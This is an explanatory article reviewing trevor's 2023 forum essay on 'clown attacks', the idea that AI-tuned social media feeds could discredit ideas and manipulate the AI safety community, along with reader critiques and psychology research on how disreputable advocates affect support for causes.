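# "AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks": the 2023 post on AI-driven manipulation of elites

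## What does the post claim?

The pseudonymous writer trevor uses the term "clown attack" for the deliberate use of low-status people as the visible advocates of an idea, so that everyone else avoids thinking about it. He described the tactic in a long essay, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, which he posted on 21 October 2023 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and a day later on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning, philosophy and artificial intelligence.

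Little is public about trevor, the post's author. In the comments he called information warfare between the US and China "my area of expertise", and he writes that he has met dozens of people who work on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area and in Washington. On his profile page he asks readers not to confuse him with the Trevor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Trevor Levin, who worked there at the time).

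He addresses the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, policy staff, funders and forum writers who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. He counts about 300 of them working on the problem full time. He criticizes them for assuming that nobody will try to break up, discredit or co-opt the community before the technical work is done.

### How the attack is supposed to work

People associate a line of thought with whoever voices it. Someone who hears an idea mainly from people they look down on will worry that taking it seriously will associate them with those people, and so will drop the subject before weighing it. The worry can be well founded. Once enough people regard a line of reasoning as low-status, anyone who pursues it does suffer for it, and trevor thinks a strong enough attack brings this about by itself. He also thinks people keep a bad impression of a topic after they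 forget the "clowns" who gave it to them.

trevor describes all this in terms borrowed from computer security. A zero day is a software flaw that its defenders do not yet know about, and he uses the term for weaknesses of the human mind. His main example is sensitivity to status. An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can reach a target, which for a person, he says, include news feeds, webcams and phones. He also calls clown attacks a way to manipulate the Overton window, the range of positions people can hold in public without losing standing.

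Three examples recur. The first is the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. trevor says people came to associate it startlingly quickly with the wildest right-wing conspiracy theories, even though anyone trying to understand 2020 to 2022 needed to estimate its probability. The second is Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). trevor is inconsistent about these, since he lists them at one point as a case of the attack but elsewhere hopes that clowns will not quite succeed in taking them over. The third is the possibility that technological progress will stop being good for people on balance, which he says the public hears about mostly from degrowthers, who want economies to shrink. In a later comment, trevor described the phrase "conspiracy theory" similarly, as a label that persuades most people that there is a consensus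 against a theory and attracts incompetent internet users to that theory.

He doesn't identify an attacker or produce evidence of a plan in any of these cases. He explains the lack of evidence by arguing that public life is full of "ambient clowns", his name for low-status advocates whom nobody planted, and that they make a real attack hard to detect. An attacker would therefore run almost no risk of exposure, and the expected cost would be roughly that of the electricity for the servers. He may well be right about the incentives, but this argument weakens his three examples, because ambient clowns would produce the same stories without an attacker.

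Scholars of protest have a related concept, the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. A clown attack works only if an embarrassing advocate harms the idea, and trevor does not consider cases in which one might help it.

### The argument in order

The essay is repetitive and its parts come in no strict sequence. Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

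1. Social status governs which thoughts people are willing to entertain. trevor supposes that evolution built this into the brain, and that it therefore affects clever people too.
2. An attacker can taint an idea by influencing who voices it, when and in what manner. The targets experience the result as their own judgement.
3. Large platforms hold behavioural data on millions of people who all use the same controlled environment, the news feed. They can vary what each person sees, measure the response, and keep whatever moves people in the desired direction.
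4. Such a search would turn up clown attacks, and it would turn up other techniques that no outsider has thought of. Somebody with the data has probably run it already.
5. States want this capability, because their military and political elites regard information warfare as a way of winning conflicts.
6. The AI safety community works on a technology that states prize, and some of its members want to pause it. That makes the community a likely target at some point in the following ten years.

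The post claims that clown attacks exist and work. It also makes the larger claim that their existence shows "powerful human thought steering technologies" are probably already in use, with AI companies having built and tested them at scale. The post opens with two confidence levels for the smaller claim: above 70% that clown attacks are prevalent and that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately use them, and above 90% that the human brain is highly vulnerable to them. For the larger claim, trevor gives no numbers, writing "probably" about the existence of the technology and "reasonably likely" about its use against AI safety.

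The step from clown attacks to the larger claim about AI is the weakest in the essay. He grants that nobody needs AI to run a clown attack, but says that inventing such techniques does require it. As one early commenter objected, people can think of putting a fool in front of an idea without any computer. If they can, the trick is no evidence that anyone has built a machine for discovering tricks, and the larger claim has to rest on means and motive. He comes close to saying this in the comments, where he writes that evidence for a specific technique was hard to find and that the process that would generate such techniques was much easier to research.

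### The means: feeds as laboratories

trevor's explanation of how the manipulation would work centres on the multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries several options, measures a reward, and shifts towards whichever does best. A platform that can show millions of users different combinations of posts can run such an algorithm continuously, without a theory of why any combination works. Academic psychologists, by contrast, need good hypotheses, which they then test once on a few hundred subjects. trevor thinks the platforms have escaped these limits entirely.

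Attackers would need to measure the results of their manipulation, and much of the post is about what they might measure. Each time a user scrolls past a social media post, the changes in scrolling speed form a curve, and users produce trillions of these curves a day. Webcams could add facial expressions and eye movements, and phones could add heart rate. Differences of a few milliseconds are noise in a small sample, but the post argues that they become usable correlations across billions of hours of recordings. An attacker could then test a strategy first on people who resemble the target, and could drop any strategy that made people suspicious, since suspicion also shows up in behaviour. Platforms would stay credible by honestly reporting what is popular 98% of the time and deciding it themselves the other 2%.

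He argues that very few organisations could do this. He names Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google, along with agencies such as the NSA, and says in the comments that he does not have OpenAI in mind. He rules out Twitter because stronger organisations could steal or corrupt its data. Staff are a smaller obstacle, since one software engineer and one data scientist would be enough if they had access to the data.

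In January 2024 trevor tied the idea to a better-known critique of social media. In the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), the former Google employee Tristan Harris says companies balance three goals when they tune a feed: keeping people scrolling, bringing them back along with their friends, and selling advertisements. Trevor adds a "fourth slot", which is moving people's opinions in any direction the company can measure, such as support for one side in a war. A clown attack would fit this slot easily. The feed would show a user low-status people discussing a topic, and high-status people ignoring or mocking it. How much weight the slot gets would depend on the company's preferences and its ties to its government, because tuning the feed to move opinions means giving up some engagement, growth or advertising.

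For support, trevor quotes at length from a handbook chapter on surveillance by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who describes firms using prediction, sentiment tracking and constant controlled experiments to manage populations as well as observe them. Andrejevic is more careful than trevor on the most important point, whether the power to predict people turns into the power to manage them. He writes that much depends on this and calls it a bet that marketers and some state agencies are making, while trevor's essay treats the power to manage people as already achieved.

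According to trevor, the technology would have to be secret because users would stop supplying the data if they knew its purpose. If it had taken hold years ago, the world would therefore look much as it does now, though he admits that it would look the same without the technology. He then places the burden of proof on anyone who says that human minds are safe, while remarking that he does not like to argue this way. His argument gives some reason to take precautions, but it does not make the technology any more likely to exist.

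### Why elites, and why AI safety

In *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* (August 2023), published two months before the clown attack essay, trevor argued that influence operations succeed by creating "human conduits", people who absorb a message and pass it on to friends in their own words. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a group believes or does. His account contradicts the common picture of propaganda as a contest for the largest number of converts. Listeners trust a friend more than a poster, and an intelligent conduit improves the message while passing it on. Some people are therefore far more useful to an attacker than others, and he expected automated systems to learn to seek them out.

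In a follow-up at the end of October 2023, trevor wrote more bluntly that information warfare is about winning over highly intelligent elites, and that the mass of the public matters as a route to them. His example is the Vietnam War. Drawing on the historian Audra Wolfe, he recounts how the Pentagon lost the goodwill of scientists because of campus protest. These scientists included some of the Jasons, a secretive group of physicists who advised it on weapons. After the press reported on their work in 1971, protesters besieged a Columbia University laboratory for three days and several Jasons resigned. The episode shows that a state can lose expert help when opinion changes. It is poor evidence of covert manipulation, since the passages he quotes describe a rift caused by the war itself. In August he had also said that he knew strong arguments both for and against a large Soviet role in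 the antiwar movement.

The author sees the AI safety community as the same kind of target. He grants that its members should be harder to predict because they differ a good deal from the average user in the data, but he considers this a technical problem that more computing power will solve. He thinks the danger is greater in a slow takeoff, a transition to very powerful AI that lasts years, during which people must live and work with strong but limited systems. Researchers would spend those years exposed to manipulation by whoever controls the systems.

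The post argues that the call for a pause makes the problem worse. It quotes a list of beliefs that Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, wrote in October 2022 and published the next year in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka thought the community should probably try to delay AI development, that this would likely mean conflict with AI companies, and that it was still worth doing. In trevor's view, such a conflict would be hopelessly lopsided in the companies' favor. People who had only begun to consider it might give themselves away by scrolling like others who had come to see technology companies as enemies.

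*Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, a follow-up from late 2023, describes what an attack might look like. In one scenario, which trevor labels as hypothetical, Amazon hires consultants from leading law firms to learn about intimidation and bluffing, and tests their theories against models of human behaviour built from social media data that it has traded with Facebook. It then studies the data of employees at Anthropic, an AI developer, to find out which safety concerns they take most seriously and which posts make them scroll in unusual ways. Amazon's executives use what they learn to bluff Anthropic's leaders and staff into speeding up AI development, entirely in face-to-face conversation. The scenario shows why he thinks exposure to a feed is dangerous even for people who believe nothing they read there, since the feed is used only to gather information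 and the manipulation happens elsewhere.

### The prediction that could prove him wrong

In his most testable statement, from the same follow-up, he gives a 95% probability that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies used automated manipulation of roughly this kind to steer opinion on the war in Ukraine, Covid, or both. He says it would count heavily against his model if they did not. They might not have done so, he says, because governments were too incompetent to notice the possibility, the engineering was too messy, or rivals kept corrupting the data.

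A reader asked whether the Twitter Files already settled the matter. These were internal company documents, released after Elon Musk bought Twitter, about how the company moderated content and dealt with officials. As trevor understood them, they were very different from what he meant, because they mostly concerned officials informally encouraging censorship in ways they could deny. He added that if this turned out to be all that had happened, it "would falsify my model".

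This prediction is a real commitment, and such commitments are too rare in writing about secret programmes. It is hard to refute, because that would take good evidence that several secretive organisations in three countries did nothing of the sort, whereas a leak could confirm it at any time. In early 2024 he conceded that leaks might take years. He also staked less on the prediction than before, saying that if nobody had used such tools in the US during the Ukraine war, this would disprove most of what he believed about governments and militaries, though not the whole model.

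### What he wants people to do

Although trevor is alarmed by the use of AI for social control, he ranks it below AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Alignment is "#1" on his list and social control is "#1a". He thinks social control has almost no importance of its own, but matters because it could wreck the alignment effort or give states a reason to speed up AI development. He repeatedly warns readers not to let it distract them.

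Most of his precautions are cheap. He tells readers to stop reasoning from vague impressions or, since that is hard, to leave the social media feeds that give them those impressions. He also advises them to cover their webcams, read printed books and papers instead of screens, and buy an ordinary clock so they can keep devices with sensors and speakers out of the bedroom. He himself uses a wireless keyboard to keep his typing away from his laptop's motion sensors. He also recommends the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, because he thinks people who have learned unusual habits of thought are harder to predict from other people's data.

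Taping over a camera is worthwhile even if the chance of an attack is tiny, so this part of the advice holds even if the larger claim is false. Giving up social media is a bigger sacrifice, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. According to trevor, leaving the feeds should reduce the risk substantially and "possibly adequately", but only someone with access to the technology could check whether it is enough.

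## How did readers respond?

*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* drew 72 comments on LessWrong. Readers liked the term "clown attack" much more than the argument around it. One called the term "phenomenal", and another found the post difficult to take seriously but said the idea had stuck. A third thought the post was probably one of the most important articles of the modern era. The post received no comments on the EA Forum, where its score was −17.

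### Length and tone

The LessWrong user lc, who thought the core of the post was reasonable, offered to rewrite it in a less "manic" tone and repost it, and trevor gratefully accepted. He said he had hoped for years that someone else would make the case, and that he might be "ambient-clowning the domain" himself, which by his own theory would do the subject real damage. When another reader asked about the rewrite, lc replied that the draft had "wasted away for ages".

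Jonathan Claybrough downvoted the post as "rambly and repetitive" and asked for a far shorter version with sources. Another reader wanted language models that would protect readers from "verbosity attacks". trevor mostly agreed. He said he had kept quiet for years because he assumed bad things happened to people who spoke up. When he noticed how vague this reason was, he panicked, typed up his handwritten notes and put the paragraphs together as fast as he could. He later wrote two shorter versions.

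M. Y. Zuo made a more serious complaint, that trevor ignored the large older literature on mass movements, memetics and group psychology and offered no new argument to make up for it. trevor apologised for one phrase that Zuo's comment had touched on but never addressed the missing literature. Zuo was right about the omission, which weakens the post because researchers can test whether disreputable advocates harm an idea.

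### "Basically nothing in it is true"

The bluntest critic called the post fun but said that "basically nothing in it is true". This reader argued that clown attacks are neither common nor very effective, and that people have been able to use low-status speakers to discredit ideas throughout human evolution. The critic also said that AI companies are too busy building AI to work on steering thought, unless that includes keeping people on a website. The critic rejected the comparison with zero days because minds are far more robust than software. A flaw in an operating system can give an attacker total control, but junk food, which the critic offered as the human equivalent, makes someone eat perhaps 5% more calories a day.

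lc replied that the calorie example showed how meaningless the comparison was. Most people alive already serve some religion, party or nation, and these can ruin lives or get people to act against their own interests without any secret technique. Political lobbying could also become more effective by degrees, without ever reaching total control. lc then restated the threat in a more plausible form. AI companies would develop tools that could change people's loyalties, intelligence agencies would steal the tools or ask for them, and the agencies would get much better results than they could previously afford.

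lc had the better of the exchange about junk food, since 5% is plainly too low a ceiling on what persuasion can do. But religions and nations work through families, schools and laws over whole lifetimes, and their success does not show that a news feed could do the same. It also makes trevor's hidden technology less necessary as an explanation for anything.

trevor answered the critic point by point. He said that modern systems exploit the weakness for status orders of magnitude more effectively than anyone had before, but gave no evidence. He also guessed that more than 90% of the staff at each big technology company had never worked on manipulation, and that perhaps 95% of the others worked only on the commercial kind. That leaves at most one employee in 200 for anything geopolitical. A guess that low fits comfortably with the fact that nobody has come forward, so it is hard to check. The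 critic offered no evidence either, and simply asserted that clown attacks do not work well.

### Why are the advertisements so bad?

Nate Showell made the most careful case against the larger claim. Psychologists once reported that subtle cues could change people's behaviour without their noticing, an effect known as social priming, but attempts to repeat the experiments failed. If researchers cannot reliably nudge people in a laboratory, Showell saw little reason to think a platform could do it in ordinary life, given that the brain is noisy and chaotic and the world is unpredictable.

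Showell's other evidence was advertising. Companies put more effort into targeting advertisements than into any other attempt to change behaviour, yet the advertisements still reach the wrong people. YouTube had not even worked out that Showell was not a Christian and had never played the video game *Skyrim*. A company that could target better would have a strong financial reason to do so. If the platforms were hiding strong powers of manipulation, their secret systems would have to be implausibly far ahead of their public ones.

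trevor replied that failures in academic psychology say little about systems with data on millions of people. He explained the bad advertisements as caution. In the mid-2010s, he said, some users saw advertisements for things they had not yet shown any sign of wanting, and they quit the platforms. Even a simple system would notice this and play safe, for example by choosing advertisements at random. LessWrong readers had therefore probably stopped seeing truly targeted ones years earlier. In January 2024 he wrote that it was unsurprising that over 95% of advertisements are poorly matched to the people who see them.

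With this reply, nothing a user observes can count against trevor's claim, because he can take a well-aimed advertisement as evidence that platforms can predict people and a badly aimed one as evidence that they are hiding it. The companies' internal records could still refute him, since they would show whether the companies had made their targeting worse on purpose and how much revenue they gave up by doing so. In January 2024, trevor suggested that it might be easier to prove him wrong on the engineering than to wait for leaks. But Showell's point about profit means that he needs such records, and he produced none.

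Showell's argument has limits too. Even if a platform can't predict what one person will buy, it may still be able to shift the average opinion of millions. trevor made a similar point when he granted that any technique would often fail and that the danger came from using social media for an hour a day. Social priming is also an imperfect comparison, because it depends on cues that people do not notice, while a clown attack needs people to see the clown. Both points support the possibility of weak influence that adds up over time, but they give little support to the post's claim that attackers can shut a thought out of someone's mind.

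### Has anyone done it on purpose?

One reader put the chance that someone had already carried out at least one deliberate clown attack at about 70%, and thought the disparagement of the Covid lab-leak hypothesis was a good candidate. Trevor's figure of over 70% was for a stronger claim, widespread use by states. The reader saw no evidence that the tactic was widespread or that AI companies used it, and suspected that governments were behind most of the attacks that had occurred.

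The same reader thought that AI safety was gaining respectability, because the heads of the major AI companies had signed a statement that AI might threaten human existence and the press no longer treated the worry as science fiction. trevor agreed with some of this and admitted that safety organisations had several times done better than he expected. He guessed that there would be a 40% chance of conflict if the community backed a pause. He had predicted an attack on AI safety at some point within ten years, so good news in 2023 did not refute him. But he had also said that companies had probably built and tested the technology already. The reader was right to ask for evidence of that, and trevor did not supply any.

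Another commenter thought that most clown attacks came from genuine clowns, not competent intelligence agencies, and that somebody had probably tried one on the lab-leak hypothesis, which "kind of worked for a few months". trevor argued that any such attack had been wildly successful, because the lab leak would probably not be a main issue in the 2024 US election even though, in his view, it mattered more than all the other issues combined. This is a poor test, since voters have many reasons to care about other things. He also conceded that the weaker methods of twentieth-century psychology might have been enough. This weakens his case, because it means that even a successful attack on the lab-leak hypothesis would not be evidence of new technology.

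Several readers described how the same thing happens without anyone directing it. Activists mock whichever opponents are easiest to mock, which makes an idea's worst advocates more prominent than its best. Dishonest debaters can always find a real fool among billions of users and show that person to a huge audience, so they don't need to plant one. trevor "absolutely" agreed with the point about activists, and took it as further proof of how well a planted clown could hide. The readers' version explains his examples better, since anyone can watch it happen.

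One commenter thought the AI safety community was discrediting itself, with Yudkowsky as the clown. The commenter complained that he had worn a trilby to public appearances and spoken in a condescending and cryptic way, which left ordinary viewers keen to retreat to a middle ground. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, offered them one, since he thought the danger exaggerated. Another reader joked that LeCun argued so badly against the dangers of AI that he was alerting people to them.

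One reader raised a different objection, about trevor's precautions. The reader pointed out that a clown attack is a blunt tool for publicly discrediting a group, so the public's vulnerability matters most, and researchers cannot change that by protecting themselves. trevor replied with another hypothetical technique, in which software tracks a person's eyes and adjusts the screen's refresh rate to cause slight eyestrain whenever a chosen concept appears. This did not answer the objection, because covering researchers' webcams would do little to help if officials and voters came to see AI safety as ridiculous.

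### Brainwashing, or something milder

Oliver Habryka, whom trevor had quoted in the post, pointed readers to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's notes on brainwashing, but said he did not mean this as a direct response. Gwern writes that brainwashing as people usually imagine it does not exist or has almost no effect, and that the belief in it came from American panic about communism after the Korean War and fear of new religions. Gwern adds that cults keep only a few percent of their recruits. A user called the gears to ascension found this hard to reconcile with personal experience of social movements, unless brainwashing means creating social pressure to agree with a group out of habit.

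trevor said that the earlier false alarms deserved consideration, but that the brain is such a muddle that somebody would surely find a way in eventually. Gwern's history is a good reason to start out sceptical of claims like his. It cannot settle what a platform might do with far more data than any cult ever had.

Thane Ruthenis suggested that trevor could defend the post as a claim about diffuse effects on whole populations, which are small for each person and build up slowly but can still decide the fate of a movement. Ruthenis argued that such effects exist, citing propaganda and feeds tuned to hold attention, but treated the idea that AI could strengthen them until they resemble brainwashing as a separate and more speculative claim. Ruthenis also advised trevor to stop using terms like "mind control", which gave his posts a hint of "mad conspiracy-theory rambling".

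The milder claim is much easier to defend, but the post makes a stronger one. In it, trevor writes that agencies can "completely deny access to specific lines of thought", and he describes attackers who search for the approach that will work on a particular person. He accepted the criticism of his tone but did not say whether he accepted the milder reading.

### A licence to believe conspiracy theories

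Someone who learns about clown attacks may start to treat ridicule as a sign that an idea is true. One reader called the post a "reverse-clown" because it lets LessWrong's high-status writers believe conspiracy theories on the grounds that these could be true ideas under attack. The same reader said that trevor calls conspiracy theorists clowns while putting forward a conspiracy theory of his own. Another said that conspiracy theorists argue this way, each insisting that their own theory is sensible and that the government planted the stupid ones to discredit it.

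trevor told the first critic to read an essay on thinking in ready-made phrases, and then took the term "conspiracy theory" apart. People conspire when they want something big, he wrote, and nobody can think about hard questions without theories. This is true, but it does not answer the worry. False ideas attract foolish advocates at least as readily as true ones do, so the presence of clowns tells a reader nothing about whether an idea is right. The most that the concept can support is advice to judge an idea on its merits, whoever holds it.

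### What trevor conceded

trevor gave ground readily when readers pressed him on particulars.

- He had repeatedly called his claims "mathematically provable". He told Zuo that this was "a pretty big mistake", as he had not meant a formal proof, and he told another reader that the argument was really a statistical induction.
- He told Showell that he should have used "zero days" far less, or not at all, because the weaknesses he had described are "very squishy and unreliable" compared with flaws in software.
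- One reader asked whether he thought intelligence agencies were promoting degrowth to discredit fears about AI. He said that he was not predicting this and had only wanted an evocative example.
- Another reader listed favourable coverage of Snowden in the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and elsewhere. trevor agreed that the large Western outlets had served him well on the subject, and said that he had been pointing to a worrying trend.
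- In January 2024 a reader asked whether he had any evidence that anyone was harvesting facial data through people's webcams. He answered, "Currently no."

Of his three recurring examples (degrowth, Snowden and the lab-leak hypothesis), he still defended only the last as a possible success for the tactic.

On webcams, he resorted to an argument from incentives and sketched how a programme might work. In his scenario, the NSA wants to find Russian intelligence officers who are cheating on their wives. It steals face and eye-tracking data from a million Russians as they scroll through Twitter, learns from other sources that 50 of the men are cheating, and looks for reactions that those 50 share and others lack. The first pattern fails, but a second works on religious men, who scroll slightly faster and show a facial tic when an influencer explains the difference between heaven and hell. The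 scenario explains his reasoning well, but it assumes that the signal exists. With 50 known cases and an almost endless number of tics to test, analysts would find some patterns by chance.

### A 30% chance of what?

A user called gull asked trevor how likely it was that AI safety would be "attacked or destroyed" by 2033. He said about 30%, because the world was changing fast and the community's possible enemies were powerful. He called any estimate under 20% naive, arguing that it would require a risk of less than 2% a year, which he thought the FTX affair alone ruled out. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in 2022, which damaged the movement's finances and reputation.

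The arithmetic is sound, since a 2% annual risk comes to about 18% over ten years. The FTX example is weaker, because FTX collapsed through its own misconduct and no adversary was attacking AI safety. Another user, Ilio, then asked whether the estimate was for an attack or for destruction, and what would show it was wrong. trevor admitted that his thinking had been muddled. He now applied the 30% to AI safety being heavily and repeatedly attacked, with significant damage "well beyond the FTX crisis". He had kept the same number for a much more severe event, and FTX, which he had treated as enough by itself to rule out a low figure, no longer qualified as an example.

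He did not give Ilio a clear test for the estimate and said the outcome would be hard to judge. But he said he should lose a lot of credit as a forecaster if the technology itself turned out to be still ten years away.

### Later uses of the term

By January 2025, posts and comments on the two forums had linked to *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* 21 times, and some of those links were trevor's own. The highest-scoring of these posts and comments was a short post from April 2024 by Trevor Levin (a different person from trevor), which received 69 points on LessWrong and 65 on the EA Forum. Levin thought that people working on AI policy relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, in which a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. He listed "clown attacks" among several models in which a radical demand makes its authors, their allies and their ideas look unreasonable.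 He suspected that the more effective people in Washington looked for small wins, though he knew of little systematic evidence either way.

In Levin's version, advocates damage their own side without any attacker. This makes it easier to test than trevor's, and people with experience of Washington quickly disputed it. One replied that big requests have an advantage because Congress now passes few bills, and those tend to be large. Another, Akash, had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None had complained that people's ideas were too radical, but they did complain about visitors who did not understand why things move slowly. Akash thought advocates do harm by being uninformed or rude, or by wasting people's time.

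Akash's informal survey is the closest thing to data in any of these discussions, but it may miss officials who dismiss an idea because of its advocates, since they may never agree to a meeting and may not know why they dismissed it. Levin replied that he regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters", a reference to a 2023 article in *TIME* in which Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Sometimes the phrase seemed to make milder proposals sound reasonable. Sometimes people used it as proof that those worried about AI wanted crazy things, and often as proof that they were at least socially clumsy and did not understand politics.

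In July 2024, a commenter in a discussion of AI politics was unsure how much of trevor's theory to believe, because trevor "routinely makes strong (and a priori unlikely) factual conspiracy claims" without evidence. The commenter also quoted lc's reply about religions and parties at length and said large parts of it rang "importantly true". The commenter expected language models to make public debate even less sane, and doubted that common sense would hold up well enough to govern AI.

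## Do people avoid ideas that low-status people defend?

A disreputable advocate could make other people like an idea less, hide their agreement with it, or not think about it at all. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* claims the last of these, which is the strongest. In it, trevor imagines a trick that would keep a roomful of people from thinking a true thought without any of them noticing, and says fear of losing status could do this.

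Psychologists have found patchy evidence of the two weaker effects. The experiments below could hardly have detected the strongest one, because asking people to rate an idea makes them think about it.

### Weak men

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a related mechanism in *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, a 2014 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. A "weak man" is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold, unlike a straw man, which nobody holds. Opponents publicize it because it is easy to defeat. Alexander's example is an atheist who attacks religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals.

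He thought this did two kinds of damage. It changes which examples of a category people think of first, so a religious speaker has to spend the first five minutes explaining that they don't picket funerals. It also inoculates people against an idea, because those who have seen a bad argument for it refuted are more likely to doubt it later, even when they hear much better arguments.

Like some of trevor's readers, Alexander assumed that nobody has to plant an idea's foolish defenders. He expected sensible members of a group to defend the fools, however reluctantly, because they cannot reliably separate themselves from the foolish ones. This would produce a loud and stupid quarrel, whereas trevor expects sensible people to fall silent. Alexander also saw a danger in worrying too much about weak men. Someone who really does have Westboro members throwing bricks through the window has a right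 to complain, even if the complaint makes other believers look bad.

### Wristbands and junk food

Alexander argued from anecdotes, but Jonah Berger and Chip Heath ran experiments in *Who Drives Divergence?* (2008). Their assistants went door to door at Stanford University selling yellow wristbands for a cancer charity. They sold 38 in one dormitory and 38 in another across campus. A week later they sold 36 more next door to the first dormitory, in a building whose residents did extra academic activities and had a reputation as geeks. Over the next week the number of people wearing the band fell by 32% in the first dormitory and by 6% in the one across campus.

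The statistical test covered only 36 students and just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). The study compared only two dormitories, so anything else that happened in either building that week could have affected the result. Some students may also have stopped wearing the band because it had become common.

A second experiment is more relevant to trevor's claim. Berger and Heath had 76 undergraduates read articles from what looked like the student newspaper. In one article, some read that graduate students ate the most junk food on campus, while others read that undergraduates did. The participants then chose snacks in a mock shop. Those who had read about graduate students picked less junk food, but only if other people could see their choices. In private, the article made no detectable difference. This supports the idea that people hide their preferences, and it counts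 against the idea that a bad association changes what they want in private.

The studies also give little support to status as the cause. In one, 34 students imagined that each of 15 groups had copied their favourite catchphrase. They were more willing to drop it if they disliked the group or found it unlike themselves, but the group's status was not a reliable predictor. Fifteen groups is too few to rule out a modest effect. But in a later study, 163 adults each named a group they did not belong to, and the estimated effect of status was almost exactly zero. In another study, students said they would abandon a hairstyle once 54% of business executives had adopted it, but not until 72% of inner-city teenagers had. They said they would keep their brand of dish soap no matter who used it.

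Berger and Heath cite earlier work in which people were less likely to endorse behaviour that low-status people supported, and other work in which people moved their attitudes away from those of obnoxious people. So trevor's claim about status has some support. But most of these results are driven by the fear of being mistaken for a kind of person one is not, and executives can trigger that fear as well as clowns can. The results are also limited in what they can show about beliefs, because a student loses very little by giving up a wristband, while someone who needs to know how a pandemic began can't just switch to a more fashionable answer.

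### Campaigners and their causes

Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined something closer to beliefs in five studies, which Faunalytics summarises in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*. Participants saw typical feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. These stereotypes made people less willing to associate with activists, and in the end less willing to do what the activists recommended.

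Judith Curry's blog post *Ironic impact of activists* (2013) quotes a description of one of the five studies. In that study, 140 Americans read an article about climate change and the need for sustainable living. A third were told that the writer was a stereotypical environmentalist, the sort who holds rallies outside laboratories. The others were told the writer was a milder environmentalist, or weren't told the writer was an environmentalist. The stereotypical description left readers less motivated to change their own habits. This is good evidence for trevor's milder claim, since only the description of the writer changed. But each group had fewer than 50 people, and the outcome was willingness to act. That could fall because readers didn't want to live like the writer, even if they accepted everything in the article.

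Extreme protest has a similar effect. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that harmful or highly disruptive protest made people identify less with the cause.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested whether the damage spreads to a movement's moderates and found that it did not. In two experiments with 2,772 people in all, participants read about a peaceful or a violent and destructive group in the animal rights or climate movement, then about a second group that was always moderate. They supported the moderate group slightly more when the first group was violent and destructive. The difference was about 0.14 standard deviations in each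 experiment, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, and a radical goal (ending all human use of animal products) lowered it by more than one standard deviation. Yet neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or back climate policy. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with trevor's argument, because people strongly disliked the embarrassing advocates but did not hold it against the idea.

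Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour this result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison. With a longer gap, the bad impression of the radicals might have spread to the moderates. They also suggest that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents convinced the public that radicals and moderates were the same group, which a clown attacker would presumably try to do. The radicals in the study were also frightening rather than foolish, so a ridiculous advocate might do a different kind of harm.

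Later evidence mostly points the same way. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 485 and 455 people, in *The Radical Flank* (2024). A radical flank raised support for moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals in the other. Outside the laboratory, the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Among 1,415 people surveyed before and after, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with the much milder Friends of the Earth.

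### "Just another conspiracy theory"

According to trevor, the label "conspiracy theory" can itself put people off an idea. Michael Wood expected the label to lower belief in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), but it didn't. He asked 150 Americans how likely various claims were, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some people and "ideas" for others. Some claims were speculative, and others were true, including the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups. The speculative claims averaged 2.46 out of 5 under both names.

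People might already have made up their minds about those claims, so Wood invented a scandal. He showed 802 people a news story about a Canadian party accused of misusing public money, with either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations" in the headline. Belief in the accusations averaged 4.81 out of 7 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance.

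Other researchers later tested a harsher wording on 1,000 American adults. Average support for the plain statement that others besides Lee Harvey Oswald were involved in killing John F. Kennedy was 6.25 on a scale from 0 to 10. Support was almost the same when the statement added the phrase "conspiracy theory" in scare quotes but called the theory justified. But it averaged only 4.78 among people who saw a statement dismissing this "unjustified belief" as "just another conspiracy theory".

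That may be a real effect of contempt. But those people had to disagree with the statement to support the theory, and on average they leaned slightly towards agreeing with it. The first group leaned towards agreeing with the opposite statement. Some people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and this alone could explain part of the gap.

Karen Douglas and colleagues proposed that people call something a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it, rather than disbelieving it because of the label. Their four studies supported this, PsyPost reported.

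Wood notes a weakness in his experiments. His participants answered anonymously, so they had no reason to fear being taken for conspiracy theorists. They might have rejected the same claims in front of other people. *The motivations and reputational consequences of spreading conspiracy theories* (Cao, van Prooijen and van Vugt, 2024) found over five studies that people generally see someone who spreads such theories as less competent and less warm, though also as more dominant. The penalty was smaller when groups were in conflict.

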